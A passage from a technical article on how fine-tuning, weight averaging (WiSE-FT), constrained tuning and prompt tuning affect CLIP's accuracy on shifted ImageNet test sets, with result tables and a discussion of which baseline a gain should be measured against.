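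CounterAnimals tests for weaknesses particular to CLIP. It compares, for example, polar bears on snow with polar bears on grass, as *SwordBench* describes. Researchers dispute whether the backgrounds explain CLIP's lower accuracy in uncommon surroundings. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that reliance on backgrounds cannot explain the whole difference. *Concept Regions Matter* estimated how much the object and the background each contributed to a prediction, and attributed only a small fraction of one CLIP model's errors on CounterAnimals to the background.

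The Waterbirds test isolates the effect of the background better, because its makers cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. The classifier only has to decide whether the bird is a waterbird or a landbird. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) gives the results for OpenAI's CLIP:

| | On water | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.3% | 70.1% |
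| Landbirds | 90.5% | 99.1% |

CLIP's accuracy falls by 18.2 points for waterbirds and 8.6 for landbirds when the background doesn't match. It therefore uses the background to some extent, despite training on 400 million images. Pasted birds can look unnatural, but every picture in the test has this problem, including those with a matching background.

More training data doesn't necessarily remove this kind of dependence. *Stranger Things* (2026) tests whether models recognise objects that appear without the things usually found near them. With a standard linear classifier, the gap between typical and atypical scenes was 19.3 points for the original DINO, 21.5 for DINOv2 and 23.9 for DINOv3, although each version was trained on more images than the last. Part of the gap comes from the linear classifier. Training it on pictures with objects pasted into them, and sampling the training pictures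 differently, reduced DINOv3's gap to 6.0 points without changing the encoder. The remaining gap probably comes from the encoder.

CLIP also makes mistakes that a conventional classifier has little opportunity to make. *From What to How* (2025) looked for parts of CLIP models that contributed more than expected to confident predictions, and found more than 220 failures. Some came from class names with two meanings, such as "crane", or compound names, such as "Egyptian cat", and others from words printed in the image. CLIP models were less easily misled than linear classifiers by irrelevant objects and backgrounds, but much more easily by ambiguous names and printed text. ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch were not designed to test for either weakness.

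### What a high score on a sketch test measures

A sketch test mostly measures whether a classifier trained on ImageNet can apply what it learned from photographs to drawings. A web-trained model has already seen millions of drawings in training, so the same test measures how well it recognises a familiar kind of image. If a ResNet-50 gets 25% on ImageNet-Sketch and a web-trained model gets 75%, the second model is much better at recognising sketches, but the 50-point difference doesn't show that it copes better with unfamiliar kinds of images.

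A reasonable reply to this criticism is that people who need a classifier for drawings want one that gets drawings right, however it learned to do so. Training on a wide range of images is a legitimate way to make a model reliable, and it has worked better on these tests than any of the special training methods tried on ImageNet. Fang and colleagues reach a similar practical conclusion and recommend more work on designing training sets.

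The reply is convincing for kinds of image that are common on the web, but less so for kinds that are rare or absent there, such as pictures from a new type of medical scanner. A high score on sketches gives little reason to expect good results on those, because it may come from training on sketches. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect their finding to hold for other kinds of image, though they tested only renditions.

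A high sketch score is also weak evidence that a model recognises objects by their overall shape, which is what Wang and colleagues wanted their test to encourage. A model that has seen many drawings of dragonflies could have learned what pen strokes on the wings usually look like, and could still rely on texture when it classifies photographs.

Researchers cannot tell from the score how much of it comes from training on drawings. Mayilvahanan and colleagues could estimate this for models trained on LAION because the dataset is open and they could train new models on parts of it. Outside researchers cannot do the same for OpenAI's original CLIP, whose training images are private.

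## What does fine-tuning do to accuracy on the shifted tests?

Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet raises its accuracy on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, but usually lowers it on drawings, ImageNet-A and other images that look less like ImageNet's. Radford and colleagues saw this when they introduced CLIP and fitted a linear classifier on their best model's image vectors, using ImageNet's labelled photographs. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 76.2% to 85.4%, while average accuracy on five shifted sets (ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A) fell from 73.3% to 71.8%.

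### CLIP before and after tuning

Wortsman and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same model and also fine-tuned it end-to-end. The model is called ViT-L/14@336px because it is a large vision transformer that takes 336-by-336-pixel images and cuts them into squares 14 pixels wide.

| | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
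| Before tuning | 76.6% | 70.5% | 89.0% | 60.9% | 69.1% | 77.7% |
| Linear classifier | 85.2% | 75.8% | 85.3% | 58.7% | 67.2% | 76.1% |
| End-to-end | 86.2% | 76.8% | 79.8% | 57.9% | 63.3% | 65.4% |

End-to-end tuning raises accuracy on ImageNet by only 1 point more than the linear classifier does, but it lowers accuracy far more on most of the shifted sets. On ImageNet-A, accuracy falls by 12.3 points, or about 920 of the 7,500 photographs. One possible reason is that ImageNet-A consists of photographs that networks trained on ImageNet misclassified, and CLIP may learn some of the same shortcuts when it is trained on ImageNet too.

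ImageNetV2 behaves differently because Recht and colleagues built it by repeating ImageNet's own collection process. Most of what a model learns about typical ImageNet photographs, or about how ImageNet's labellers used class names, also applies to ImageNetV2. Its score still rises less than the ImageNet score, so the gap between the two grows from 6.1 points before tuning to 9.4 after end-to-end tuning. The curve that Taori and colleagues fitted predicts a gap of 8.6 points for a model with 88.3% on ImageNet, and a little more for a less accurate one. The tuned CLIP therefore scores about as well on ImageNetV2 as a standard model with the same ImageNet accuracy would, and has lost most of its effective robustness even on this test, where its score rose.

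The losses differ between models. The next table shows the results of end-to-end tuning for other models Wortsman and colleagues tried, including a smaller CLIP model and two CLIP-style families from Google, ALIGN and BASIC.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-Sketch | Average of five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.3% → 81.3% | 49.8% → 36.7% | 48.2% → 46.3% | 58.1% → 53.8% |
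| ALIGN | 76.4% → 88.2% | 75.9% → 76.3% | 67.9% → 69.1% | 74.6% → 75.0% |
| ViT-H, trained on JFT-300M | 72.9% → 85.4% | 58.4% → 60.8% | 57.0% → 62.8% | 65.3% → 69.8% |
| BASIC-M | 81.4% → 86.2% | 66.7% → 63.7% | 67.4% → 64.3% | 74.5% → 73.2% |
| BASIC-L | 85.6% → 87.5% | 85.7% → 72.1% | 76.2% → 68.0% | 84.1% → 76.3% |

On average, ALIGN improved slightly and the JFT model improved clearly, while BASIC-L lost almost 8 points. It is hard to say how much of this comes from the models themselves, because they were also tuned differently. For example, BASIC-L was tuned on only half of the ImageNet images and with a contrastive objective. The JFT model's starting score may also be too low, because the model had learned JFT's classes rather than captions, and the team could match only 973 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes to a JFT class.

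### The learning rate

How much accuracy fine-tuning loses on the shifted tests depends partly on settings that barely affect ImageNet accuracy. One is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 for 10 epochs (passes through the training images) at a learning rate of 0.00003, and again at a tenth of that rate. The two models' accuracy differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points under distribution shift.

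Over a wider range, raising the learning rate from 0.0000001 to 0.00003 increased accuracy on ImageNet by 5 points but reduced it under shift by 8. Anyone who picks the settings with the best ImageNet validation score, as is usual, could therefore end up with one of the less robust models without knowing it. The team saw similar trends with stronger data augmentation.

Published results for ordinary fine-tuning therefore vary. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) lists an ordinarily fine-tuned ViT-B/16 with 81.3% on ImageNet, the same as in the table above. But its ImageNet-A figure, taken from an earlier paper, is 44.5% instead of 36.7%, and its ImageNet-R figure is 71.3% instead of 65.6%. Both models started as the same CLIP, so the difference presumably comes from the tuning settings. A new method that gets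 46% on ImageNet-A would beat the table's result by about 9 points and the paper's by 1.5, but either way it would do worse than CLIP before fine-tuning.

### Distorted features

Training on good photographs can make a model worse at other pictures. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, propose that this happens because fine-tuning changes the encoder unevenly. It alters how the encoder represents images like the training images but changes its representation of other images less. The last layer then adapts to the altered representations and no longer fits the others.

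They prove a version of this for a very simple network with two layers and no non-linear steps. The encoder is a matrix $B$, the last layer is a vector $v$, and the output is $f(x) = v^\top B x$. Training reduces the squared error over the training examples,

$$L(v,B) = \sum_i \left(v^\top B x_i - y_i\right)^2,$$

by repeatedly moving $v$ and $B$ a small step against the gradient. For the encoder, the gradient is

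$$\nabla_B L = 2\sum_i \left(v^\top B x_i - y_i\right) v\, x_i^\top .$$

Every term ends in a training input $x_i$. If a direction $u$ is perpendicular to all the training inputs, then $x_i^\top u = 0$ for every $i$, and the step does not change $Bu$. Training therefore changes the encoder only in directions that the training data covers.

A toy example shows the harm. Suppose the right answer is always $2x_1 + 2x_2$, and pre-training has produced an encoder that computes $x_1 + x_2$. The last layer only has to multiply this by 2. But in all the training examples, $x_2$ is zero.

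If the encoder stays fixed, training sets the multiplier to 2 and the model is correct on all inputs, including those where $x_2$ is not zero. If training changes both layers together, starting from a multiplier of 0 and taking very small steps, it ends with a multiplier of about 1.25 and an encoder that computes $1.60x_1 + x_2$. The full model then multiplies $x_1$ by 2, which fits the training data perfectly, but it multiplies $x_2$ by only 1.25 instead of the correct 2. Stopping early wouldn't help, because the multiplier never rises above 1.25 during training. Kumar and colleagues also prove a more general form of this result about early stopping.

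The proposed remedy is to fit the last layer first, with the encoder fixed, and then tune the whole network. In the example, the multiplier is already 2 when end-to-end tuning begins, so the error is zero and the weights don't change. In a real network some error remains, but tuning should change the encoder less than it would without the first step.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on ten shifted datasets, including ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch, with the pre-trained encoders CLIP and MoCo-v2. End-to-end tuning averaged 85% accuracy on the reference sets and 59% on the shifted ones, compared with 83% and 66% for a linear classifier. Fitting the last layer before tuning end to end scored about 1 point higher than end-to-end tuning alone on the reference sets and 10 points higher on the shifted ones. As the theory predicts, end-to-end tuning changed the encoder's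 vectors more for familiar images than for shifted ones, and fitting the last layer first made both changes 10 to 100 times smaller.

The theory applies only when the pre-trained features are good and the shift is large. Kumar and colleagues found that end-to-end tuning could do better than a linear classifier on the shifted images too when the encoder was weaker or the shifted set was very close to the reference set. In the first table, end-to-end tuning beats the linear classifier on ImageNetV2, which fits this pattern.

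*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports the opposite ranking. Across seven ways of tuning and six kinds of training image, such as infographics and quick drawings, the linear classifier had the lowest accuracy on other kinds of image (61%) and end-to-end tuning had the highest (73%). The other methods were about as good as end-to-end tuning. The encoder may represent some training images, such as quick drawings, poorly, so Kumar and colleagues' first condition may not have held. Models tuned on realistic pictures, the kind closest to the pre-training data, were also less accurate on other kinds (64%) than models tuned on infographics (73%). The effect of tuning on accuracy elsewhere seems to depend a good deal on the tuning images.

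Feature distortion also cannot fully explain CLIP's losses. Fitting a linear classifier leaves the encoder unchanged, yet it lowered the accuracy of ViT-L/14@336px by 3.7 points on ImageNet-R and 2.2 on ImageNet-Sketch. Those losses must come from the new last layer. Wortsman and colleagues began end-to-end tuning with the last layer made from captions, which already got 76.6% of ImageNet right, rather than with a random last layer, the main cause of distortion in the theory. Accuracy on ImageNet-A still fell by 12.3 points.

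### Effective robustness during tuning

In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) measured models after every epoch instead of only at the end. Most of the models were Google's Big Transfer networks, which are large ResNets pre-trained on ImageNet, ImageNet-21K or JFT. During fine-tuning, effective robustness rose, peaked and then declined. By the time training converged, it was gone on ImageNetV2, but the same model kept some of it on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Networks that started from random weights never had noticeable effective robustness.

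This loss differs from CLIP's fall on ImageNet-A because accuracy on both the reference and shifted sets was still rising while effective robustness ($\rho$) declined. Relative robustness ($\tau$), measured from an earlier stage of tuning, was therefore positive. Some of the decline in $\rho$ may simply reflect the model's increasing exposure to ImageNet.

The peak was higher for larger models and for larger, more varied pre-training data. It was also higher when the team tuned on difficult examples, though those models reached lower accuracy on the reference set. At the peak, the models correctly classified about 10% of the examples that every other model in the comparison got wrong, so they were making different mistakes. By the end of fine-tuning, they had become more like ordinary ImageNet classifiers.

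The pattern hardly changed with the learning rate, the loss function or the choice between tuning the last layer and tuning everything. Wortsman and colleagues found that the learning rate matters a lot. The two results are compatible because Andreassen and colleagues looked at the height and shape of the whole path, and a lower learning rate may only leave a model at an earlier point on it. Stopping at the peak isn't satisfactory, because reference accuracy there is well below what full tuning achieves. Andreassen and colleagues tried several remedies, but none kept effective robustness high at high accuracy.

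### Shape, texture and confidence

*Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* makes a broader comparison, covering 84 zero-shot CLIP models and 44 tuned on ImageNet. One of its tests uses pictures like Geirhos and colleagues' cat with elephant skin to measure how often a model classifies by shape rather than texture. CLIP models chose the shape more often than other ImageNet classifiers did, and tuning reduced the difference. The share of shape choices fell from 57.5% to 40.1% for ViT-B/32, a small CLIP model, and from 47.3% to 34.5% for ViT-B/16.

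The ImageNet photographs alone don't seem to be responsible, because tuning the same two models on them with CLIP's contrastive objective left the shares at 56.1% and 44.8%. Tuning on larger images made models slightly more accurate on ImageNet, but they chose the texture more often and did worse on photographs repainted in other textures.

The largest CLIP model lost more on ImageNet-A, which contains photographs, than on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings. A weaker preference for shape can hardly explain that difference, so it may not explain the losses on drawings either. The objections to the cat-and-elephant test also apply here.

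The fine-tuned models were generally more accurate than the zero-shot ones but less well calibrated, both on ImageNet and on the shifted sets. A well-calibrated classifier is right about 80% of the time when it gives 80% confidence. Rescaling the confidence using some ImageNet images improved calibration in both groups, but the zero-shot models remained better calibrated.

### Weight averaging

The untouched model is better on most shifted images and the tuned model is better on ImageNet, so Wortsman and colleagues combined the two by averaging their weights. They call the method WiSE-FT. If $\theta_0$ is the list of all the weights before tuning and $\theta_1$ is the same list after tuning, the combined model has the weights

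$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1 .$$

$\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. Setting it to 0 gives the original model, and setting it to 1 gives the fine-tuned model. At 0.5, every weight is halfway between its old and new values, so a weight that went from 0.2 to 0.6 becomes 0.4. The result is a single network of the usual size, so it takes no longer to run, and trying another value of $\alpha$ requires no further training.

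The table shows the results for CLIP ViT-B/16 after end-to-end tuning.

| $\alpha$ | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (untouched) | 68.3% | 61.9% | 77.6% | 48.2% | 53.0% | 49.8% |
| 0.10 | 72.9% | 65.7% | 79.4% | 50.8% | 55.7% | 52.5% |
| 0.25 | 77.8% | 69.9% | 80.1% | 53.1% | 57.4% | 54.6% |
| 0.40 | 80.5% | 72.1% | 79.6% | 54.1% | 57.7% | 53.8% |
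| 0.50 | 81.7% | 72.8% | 78.7% | 53.9% | 57.3% | 52.2% |
| 0.60 | 82.4% | 72.9% | 77.2% | 53.4% | 56.2% | 50.0% |
| 0.75 | 82.6% | 73.1% | 73.9% | 51.8% | 54.3% | 46.0% |
| 1 (tuned) | 81.3% | 70.9% | 65.6% | 46.3% | 49.6% | 36.7% |

Accuracy on ImageNet-A rises from 49.8% for the untouched model to 54.6% a quarter of the way to the tuned model ($\alpha = 0.25$), then falls to 36.7% for the tuned model itself. At $\alpha = 0.25$, the averaged model also gains 9.5 of the 13 points that full tuning adds on ImageNet. At $\alpha = 0.6$, it is more accurate than the tuned model on ImageNet and as accurate as the untouched model on ImageNet-A.

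The best value of $\alpha$ varies by test, at about 0.25 for ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, 0.4 for ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet, and around 0.7 for ImageNetV2 and ImageNet itself. Wortsman and colleagues recommend 0.5 when nothing is known about the images the model will be used on, since picking the best value for each test requires looking at the test scores. At 0.5, this model scores 2.4 points higher on ImageNet-A than the original model and 15.5 points higher than the fine-tuned one. The larger ViT-L/14@336px, also at 0.5, gets 86.8% on ImageNet, 79.9% on ImageNet-A and 64.7% on ImageNet-Sketch, all higher than its scores before and after fine-tuning.

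### Why averaging the weights works

The reason is easiest to see when tuning changes only the last layer. The class scores are then $g(x)^\top W$, with the same image vector $g(x)$ for both models, and

$$g(x)^\top\big[(1-\alpha)W_0 + \alpha W_1\big] = (1-\alpha)\,g(x)^\top W_0 + \alpha\,g(x)^\top W_1 .$$

Averaging the weights is therefore the same as averaging the two models' scores, and the combined answer tends to match that of the more confident model. In an invented example, the untouched model gives a drawing a score of 8 for "lemon" and 3 for "tennis ball", while the tuned model gives it 5 and 6. The averages are 6.5 and 4.5, so the combined answer is "lemon".

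Combining the models helps only if each is more confident where it is more often right, and Wortsman and colleagues found that this was the case. The gap between the highest and second-highest scores was larger for the untouched model on the shifted sets and for the tuned model on ImageNet. When the two disagreed, the combined model's prediction matched the untouched model's more often than the tuned model's on every shifted set except ImageNetV2. The two models also made fairly different mistakes, so one could correct the other.

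The argument fails for end-to-end tuning because a deep network's output is not linear in its weights. Averaging two networks that started from different random weights usually gives a network no better than chance. The two networks can store the same feature in different places, so averaging mixes unrelated features.

A tuned model and its own starting point have much less of this problem, if they have it at all. Tuning begins at $\theta_0$ and makes fairly small changes, so a given weight probably still does a similar job in both. Earlier experiments had found that accuracy often stays high along the straight line between the weights of two models tuned from the same start. Wortsman and colleagues observed the same between the starting model and the tuned one. On ImageNet and all five shifted sets, every point on the line did at least as well as the matching weighted average of the two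 end scores. For ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-A, that average is about 43% at the halfway point, but the model there scored 52.2%. This pattern has been observed but not proved, and nobody has fully explained why the line also passes through models that do better than both ends.

Lower learning rates, shorter training and a penalty for moving the weights away from $\theta_0$ all gave worse combinations of reference and shifted accuracy than averaging the weights did. Keeping a running average of the weights during tuning could match it, which makes sense because one version of that method is mathematically a form of the same averaging. Running both models and averaging their outputs also worked but took twice as much computation.

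Averaging can leave a model less accurate on the shifted tests than it was before fine-tuning. BASIC-L, the strongest model in the study, scored 85.7% on ImageNet-A before fine-tuning and 83.2% after averaging with $\alpha = 0.5$. It also lost 2.6 points on ImageNet-Sketch and 1.2 on ImageNet-R. A smaller $\alpha$ would have avoided these losses, but the standard advice is to use 0.5.

### What newer methods constrain

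Most later methods try to keep the model close to its starting point during tuning instead of pulling it back afterwards. They differ in what they try to keep close. Morelli and colleagues compare several of these methods on ViT-B/16. The table shows how many percentage points each gains or loses relative to the model before fine-tuning, whose accuracy in their comparison is 68.3% on ImageNet, 77.7% on ImageNet-R, 50.0% on ImageNet-A and 48.3% on ImageNet-Sketch.

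| Method | What it keeps or constrains | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tuning | Nothing | +13.0 | −6.4 | −5.5 | +0.8 |
| FLYP | CLIP's contrastive objective, with captions made from class names | +14.3 | −6.3 | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| CAR-FT | How the model matches images to descriptions of their context | +13.6 | −2.1 | 0.0 | +3.2 |
| CaRot | As FLYP, plus agreement with a running average of the model | +14.8 | −1.5 | +1.3 | +3.6 |
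| StarFT | As FLYP, plus the original responses to captions with irrelevant details | +14.6 | 0.0 | +3.7 | +4.2 |
| Weight averaging, $\alpha = 0.5$ | Nothing during tuning | +13.4 | +1.0 | +2.2 | +5.6 |
| L2 penalty | The image vector | +14.5 | +0.9 | +2.4 | +4.8 |
| SAE-FT | The set of features in the image vector | +14.6 | +0.8 | +2.6 | +5.1 |

All of them gain about 13 to 15 points on ImageNet, while the gains on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R are small and sometimes negative. Contrastive tuning largely preserved the preference for shape in the comparison of 84 and 44 models, but FLYP, which tunes contrastively, loses as much on ImageNet-R as ordinary tuning does. Keeping that preference is apparently not enough to keep accuracy on renditions.

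SAE-FT is Morelli and colleagues' own method. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few "features" chosen from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person could name. The picture of a fire engine, for example, might activate "ladder" and "red paint". The method works as follows:

1. Train the autoencoder on the image vectors of the untouched CLIP, then freeze it.
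2. During tuning, run every training image through both the untouched model and the one in training, and compare the two vectors and their features.
3. Penalise any part of the change in the vector that the dictionary cannot express.
4. Penalise any feature that is active now but was inactive in the untouched model.

The model can still make existing features stronger or weaker. In one example, CLIP labelled a pirate ship "schooner" before fine-tuning. Afterwards, the schooner feature was still active, but the pirate-ship feature had become stronger and the model labelled the image correctly. The autoencoder isn't used after fine-tuning, so the final model runs as fast as the original.

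The L2 penalty is much simpler than SAE-FT. It adds the squared distance between the old and new image vectors to the training loss, regardless of which features changed. Its scores are almost the same as those of SAE-FT, and the 0.2-point difference on ImageNet-A is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.4 between SAE-FT training runs. Morelli and colleagues call SAE-FT's gain over such penalties marginal and say its main benefit is that people can inspect what changed.

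The difference was clearer on iWildCam, a set of camera-trap pictures on which untouched CLIP does very badly. On new camera locations, SAE-FT scored 38.1, compared with 34.7 for the L2 penalty, 35.6 for ordinary tuning and 11.0 for the untouched model. These scores are averages over species rather than plain accuracy, and the standard deviation between runs was 1.6. Holding the vector in place may work poorly when the original vector isn't much use for the task.

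Morelli and colleagues compared image vectors before and after tuning, using a similarity measure that is 1 when the overall arrangement of the vectors is unchanged. It was 0.40 after ordinary tuning, 0.83 with weight averaging and about 1 with either penalty. The large change under ordinary tuning fits Kumar and colleagues' account of distorted features. But weight averaging does about as well as the two penalties on the shifted sets, despite changing the vectors considerably more, so keeping the vectors closer to the originals doesn't consistently improve scores.

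In *Efficient and Versatile Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-shot Models*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues also reduce the resources needed for tuning. They freeze all of CLIP's weights and train small added modules called adapters, which amount to 13% of the encoders' weights. Each adapter is a matrix $A$ that turns the output $X$ of a frozen layer into $X + XA$. After training, multiplying $A$ by $\alpha$ gives the same layer as a weighted average of the old and new weights, so there is no need to store two complete models. During training, they also switch adapters off at random and keep a running average of the adapters' weights.

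*Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) penalises changes in the function the model computes rather than in its weights. It reports higher accuracy on both reference and shifted sets across a range of CLIP models, with further gains when combined with averaging. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) adds a penalty that favours simpler functions, and tests it on ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 with and without weight averaging.

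*The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) covers adversarial attacks as well as natural shifts. Under attack, CLIP and the earlier tuning methods it compares all get close to 0% on ImageNet and its variants, so methods that protected accuracy on unusual photographs did not protect it on deliberately altered ones. On unaltered ImageNet-A photographs, it reports 50.1% for CLIP without fine-tuning and 47.6% for weight averaging, which makes averaging look harmful. Wortsman and colleagues reported 52.2% for weight averaging with the same kind of model. The 47.6% figure is close to their result for $\alpha = 0.7$, so the disagreement could come from a different choice of $\alpha$, but it could also come from different tuning settings.

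Most of these comparisons use ViT-B/16, a 2021 model that scores about 50% on ImageNet-A before fine-tuning. The largest Perception Encoder starts at 92.6%, so it can gain at most 7.4 points there and could lose far more. BASIC-L, which also started high, lost 13.6 points on ImageNet-A after ordinary fine-tuning, while the smaller BASIC-M lost 3.0. That is only one pair of models, but a method that adds 2 or 3 points to ViT-B/16 may add nothing to a much stronger encoder.

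## Which earlier score should a gain be measured against?

Comparing a fine-tuned model with the same model before tuning shows whether fine-tuning helped. A paper about a new tuning method may instead compare its model with one tuned in the ordinary way, which shows whether the new method is better than ordinary tuning. The same model can show a large gain in one comparison and a small gain in the other.

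### One result, two gains

The table shows Wortsman and colleagues' measurements of CLIP ViT-L/14@336px before fine-tuning, after ordinary end-to-end fine-tuning, and with the weights from before and after averaged equally.

| | Untouched | Tuned | Averaged | Gain over tuned | Gain over untouched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6% | 86.2% | 86.8% | +0.6 | +10.2 |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.5% | 76.8% | 79.5% | +2.7 | +9.0 |
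| ImageNet-R | 89.0% | 79.8% | 89.4% | +9.6 | +0.4 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9% | 57.9% | 64.7% | +6.8 | +3.8 |
| ObjectNet | 69.1% | 63.3% | 71.1% | +7.8 | +2.0 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7% | 65.4% | 79.9% | +14.5 | +2.2 |

On ImageNet-A, the averaged model scores 14.5 points higher than the tuned one, which is almost 1,090 of the 7,500 photographs. Its lead over the untouched model is only 2.2 points, or 165 photographs. If $a_0$, $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the accuracies of the untouched, tuned and averaged models, then

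$$a_2 - a_1 = (a_2 - a_0) + (a_0 - a_1).$$

The last bracket is the accuracy that ordinary tuning lost. On ImageNet-A it is 12.3 points, so about 85% of the 14.5-point gain comes from avoiding that loss. Avoiding the loss also accounts for 9.2 of the 9.6 points gained on ImageNet-R, but only 3.0 of the 6.8 on ImageNet-Sketch, where more than half of the gain is new accuracy.

The opposite problem occurs on ImageNetV2, where ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy by 6.3 points and weight averaging added another 2.7. The total gain of 9.0 points over the original model therefore overstates the effect of weight averaging.

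Both columns of gains are correct, but they apply to different teams. A team that already fine-tunes its models in the ordinary way would gain 14.5 points on ImageNet-A by adding weight averaging. If a team uses CLIP without fine-tuning and is deciding whether to start, the gain from fine-tuning with weight averaging would be 2.2 points.

### What each comparison can show

A third comparison uses the baseline curve, which predicts a standard model's shifted accuracy from its reference accuracy.

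| Compare the new model with | Question | What remains possible without it |
|---|---|---|
| The untouched model | Did tuning help or harm? | The gain is only a smaller loss |
| Ordinary tuning with the same data and budget | Did the new method matter? | Any tuning on that data would have done as well |
| The baseline curve | Is the gain more than general accuracy would bring? | The model improved on all images, with no special benefit on the shifted ones |

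The BASIC-L results show why the score before fine-tuning is necessary. On ImageNet-A, a test set of unusual photographs, the weight-averaged model scored 2.5 points lower than the model before fine-tuning, even though it scored 11.1 points higher than the model with ordinary fine-tuning.

A comparison with ordinary tuning is fair only if the ordinary run uses the same images, a similar amount of computing and equally carefully chosen settings. The learning-rate experiments showed that two ordinary runs can score almost the same on ImageNet but differ by as much as 8 points on shifted images. A new method can therefore beat a badly chosen control by several points even if the method itself contributes nothing.

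The averaged model gained 9.0 points on ImageNetV2, but its effective robustness, measured against the baseline curve for standard models, fell from about 6 points to about 2. Standard models about as accurate on ImageNet as the untouched CLIP (76.6%) score roughly 12 points lower on ImageNetV2, and those about as accurate as the averaged model (86.8%) score roughly 9 points lower. A standard model that made the same improvement on ImageNet would therefore gain about 13 points on ImageNetV2. Averaging still preserved more of CLIP's advantage on this test than ordinary fine-tuning does. Part of the fall in effective robustness may only reflect the model's greater familiarity with ImageNet.

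### Recording the score before tuning

The best time to measure the original model is before fine-tuning starts. The researcher then has to choose the captions, class names and image size without knowing which choice would make the later gain look largest, and can evaluate the tuned model with the same settings. Someone who measures the baseline afterwards might, without meaning to mislead, check a high score more carefully than a low one, because a high baseline makes the gain smaller.

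Measuring first also helps to find mistakes in the evaluation code before money is spent on tuning. If a well-known model scores far below its developer's published figure, the code is probably at fault.

The published score is useful for checking the new measurement but can't replace it. OpenAI reported 77.2% on ImageNet-A for ViT-L/14@336px, and Wortsman and colleagues got 77.7% when they reran the model in their own code. OpenAI's score was also lower on ImageNet-Sketch (60.2% versus 60.9%), but it was higher on ObjectNet (70.0% versus 69.1%).

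Two teams' scores agree well if they differ by less than 1 point, but a difference of that size matters when the gain is small. On ObjectNet, the averaged model gains 2.0 points over the rerun score and 1.1 over the published one. The rerun score is the better baseline because the same code produced the averaged model's score.

Class names can make a larger difference. Wortsman and colleagues used ImageNet's names for the ObjectNet scores above, but they note that ObjectNet's own names raise zero-shot CLIP's score by 2.3 points. That would put the untouched model at about 71.4%, slightly above the averaged model's 71.1%. The averaged model might also improve with better names, so this doesn't rule out a gain. But a paper could report a gain of about 2 points, or none, depending on which names it used for each model.

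Image size and cropping also need to be the same for both scores. In the cropping experiments on ImageNet-A, larger input images alone raised a ResNeXt-101's score by 1.6 points, and combining ten crops raised an unmodified CLIP model's score by 7 points.

ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R each cover only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so a model's accuracy on them can depend on whether it chooses among all 1,000 classes or only those 200. If it ranks a class outside the 200 first and the correct class second, it is wrong when choosing among 1,000 and right when choosing among 200. Removing wrong options never lowers the correct class's rank, so restricting the choice can only raise accuracy or leave it unchanged. If a researcher scores the untouched model among 1,000 classes and the tuned one among 200, some of the apparent gain comes from having fewer classes to choose from.

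### Learned captions and hand-written ones

The choice of caption affects the baseline score, and this effect changed the conclusions of a line of research. *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* (2021) introduced CoOp, which keeps CLIP's weights fixed and tunes only the caption. It replaces the words "a photo of a" with a few adjustable vectors, places them beside each class name, and trains them on labelled images, typically 16 per class. The baseline was unmodified CLIP with a single caption, "a photo of a" followed by the class name.

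With four learned prompt vectors, CoOp raised the ImageNet accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16 from 66.73% to 71.73%. Accuracy also rose on all four shifted test sets in the paper, for example from 47.77% to 49.93% on ImageNet-A and from 73.96% to 75.14% on ImageNet-R. The CoOp paper called it surprising that training on ImageNet had made CLIP more robust.

Radford and colleagues had already found that averaging the vectors of 80 hand-written captions improves CLIP without any tuning. The CoOp paper compared its method with such an ensemble only on ImageNet, where the ensemble got 68.74%. Measured against the ensemble, CoOp's advantage there was about 3 points instead of about 5.

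The comparison on shifted images came a year later, in *Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Zero-Shot Generalization in Vision-Language Models* (2022). It tested both CoOp and its successor CoCoOp, in which a small network adjusts the caption to each image. The paper's own method, TPT, needs no labelled images. For every test image, TPT:

1. makes 63 random crops and adds the original image;
2. keeps the 10% of these views on which CLIP is most confident;
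3. adjusts the caption vectors by one step, so that the average prediction over those views becomes more confident;
4. classifies the image with the adjusted caption.

The table shows the gains of all three methods on ViT-B/16, in percentage points, calculated from the scores in that paper.

| Method | Untouched CLIP uses | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
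| CoOp | 1 caption | +4.78 | +3.34 | +1.84 | +1.23 | +1.90 |
| CoOp | 80 captions | +3.17 | +2.32 | −0.18 | −2.44 | −0.25 |
| CoCoOp | 1 caption | +4.29 | +3.21 | +2.76 | +2.20 | +2.66 |
| CoCoOp | 80 captions | +2.68 | +2.19 | +0.74 | −1.47 | +0.51 |
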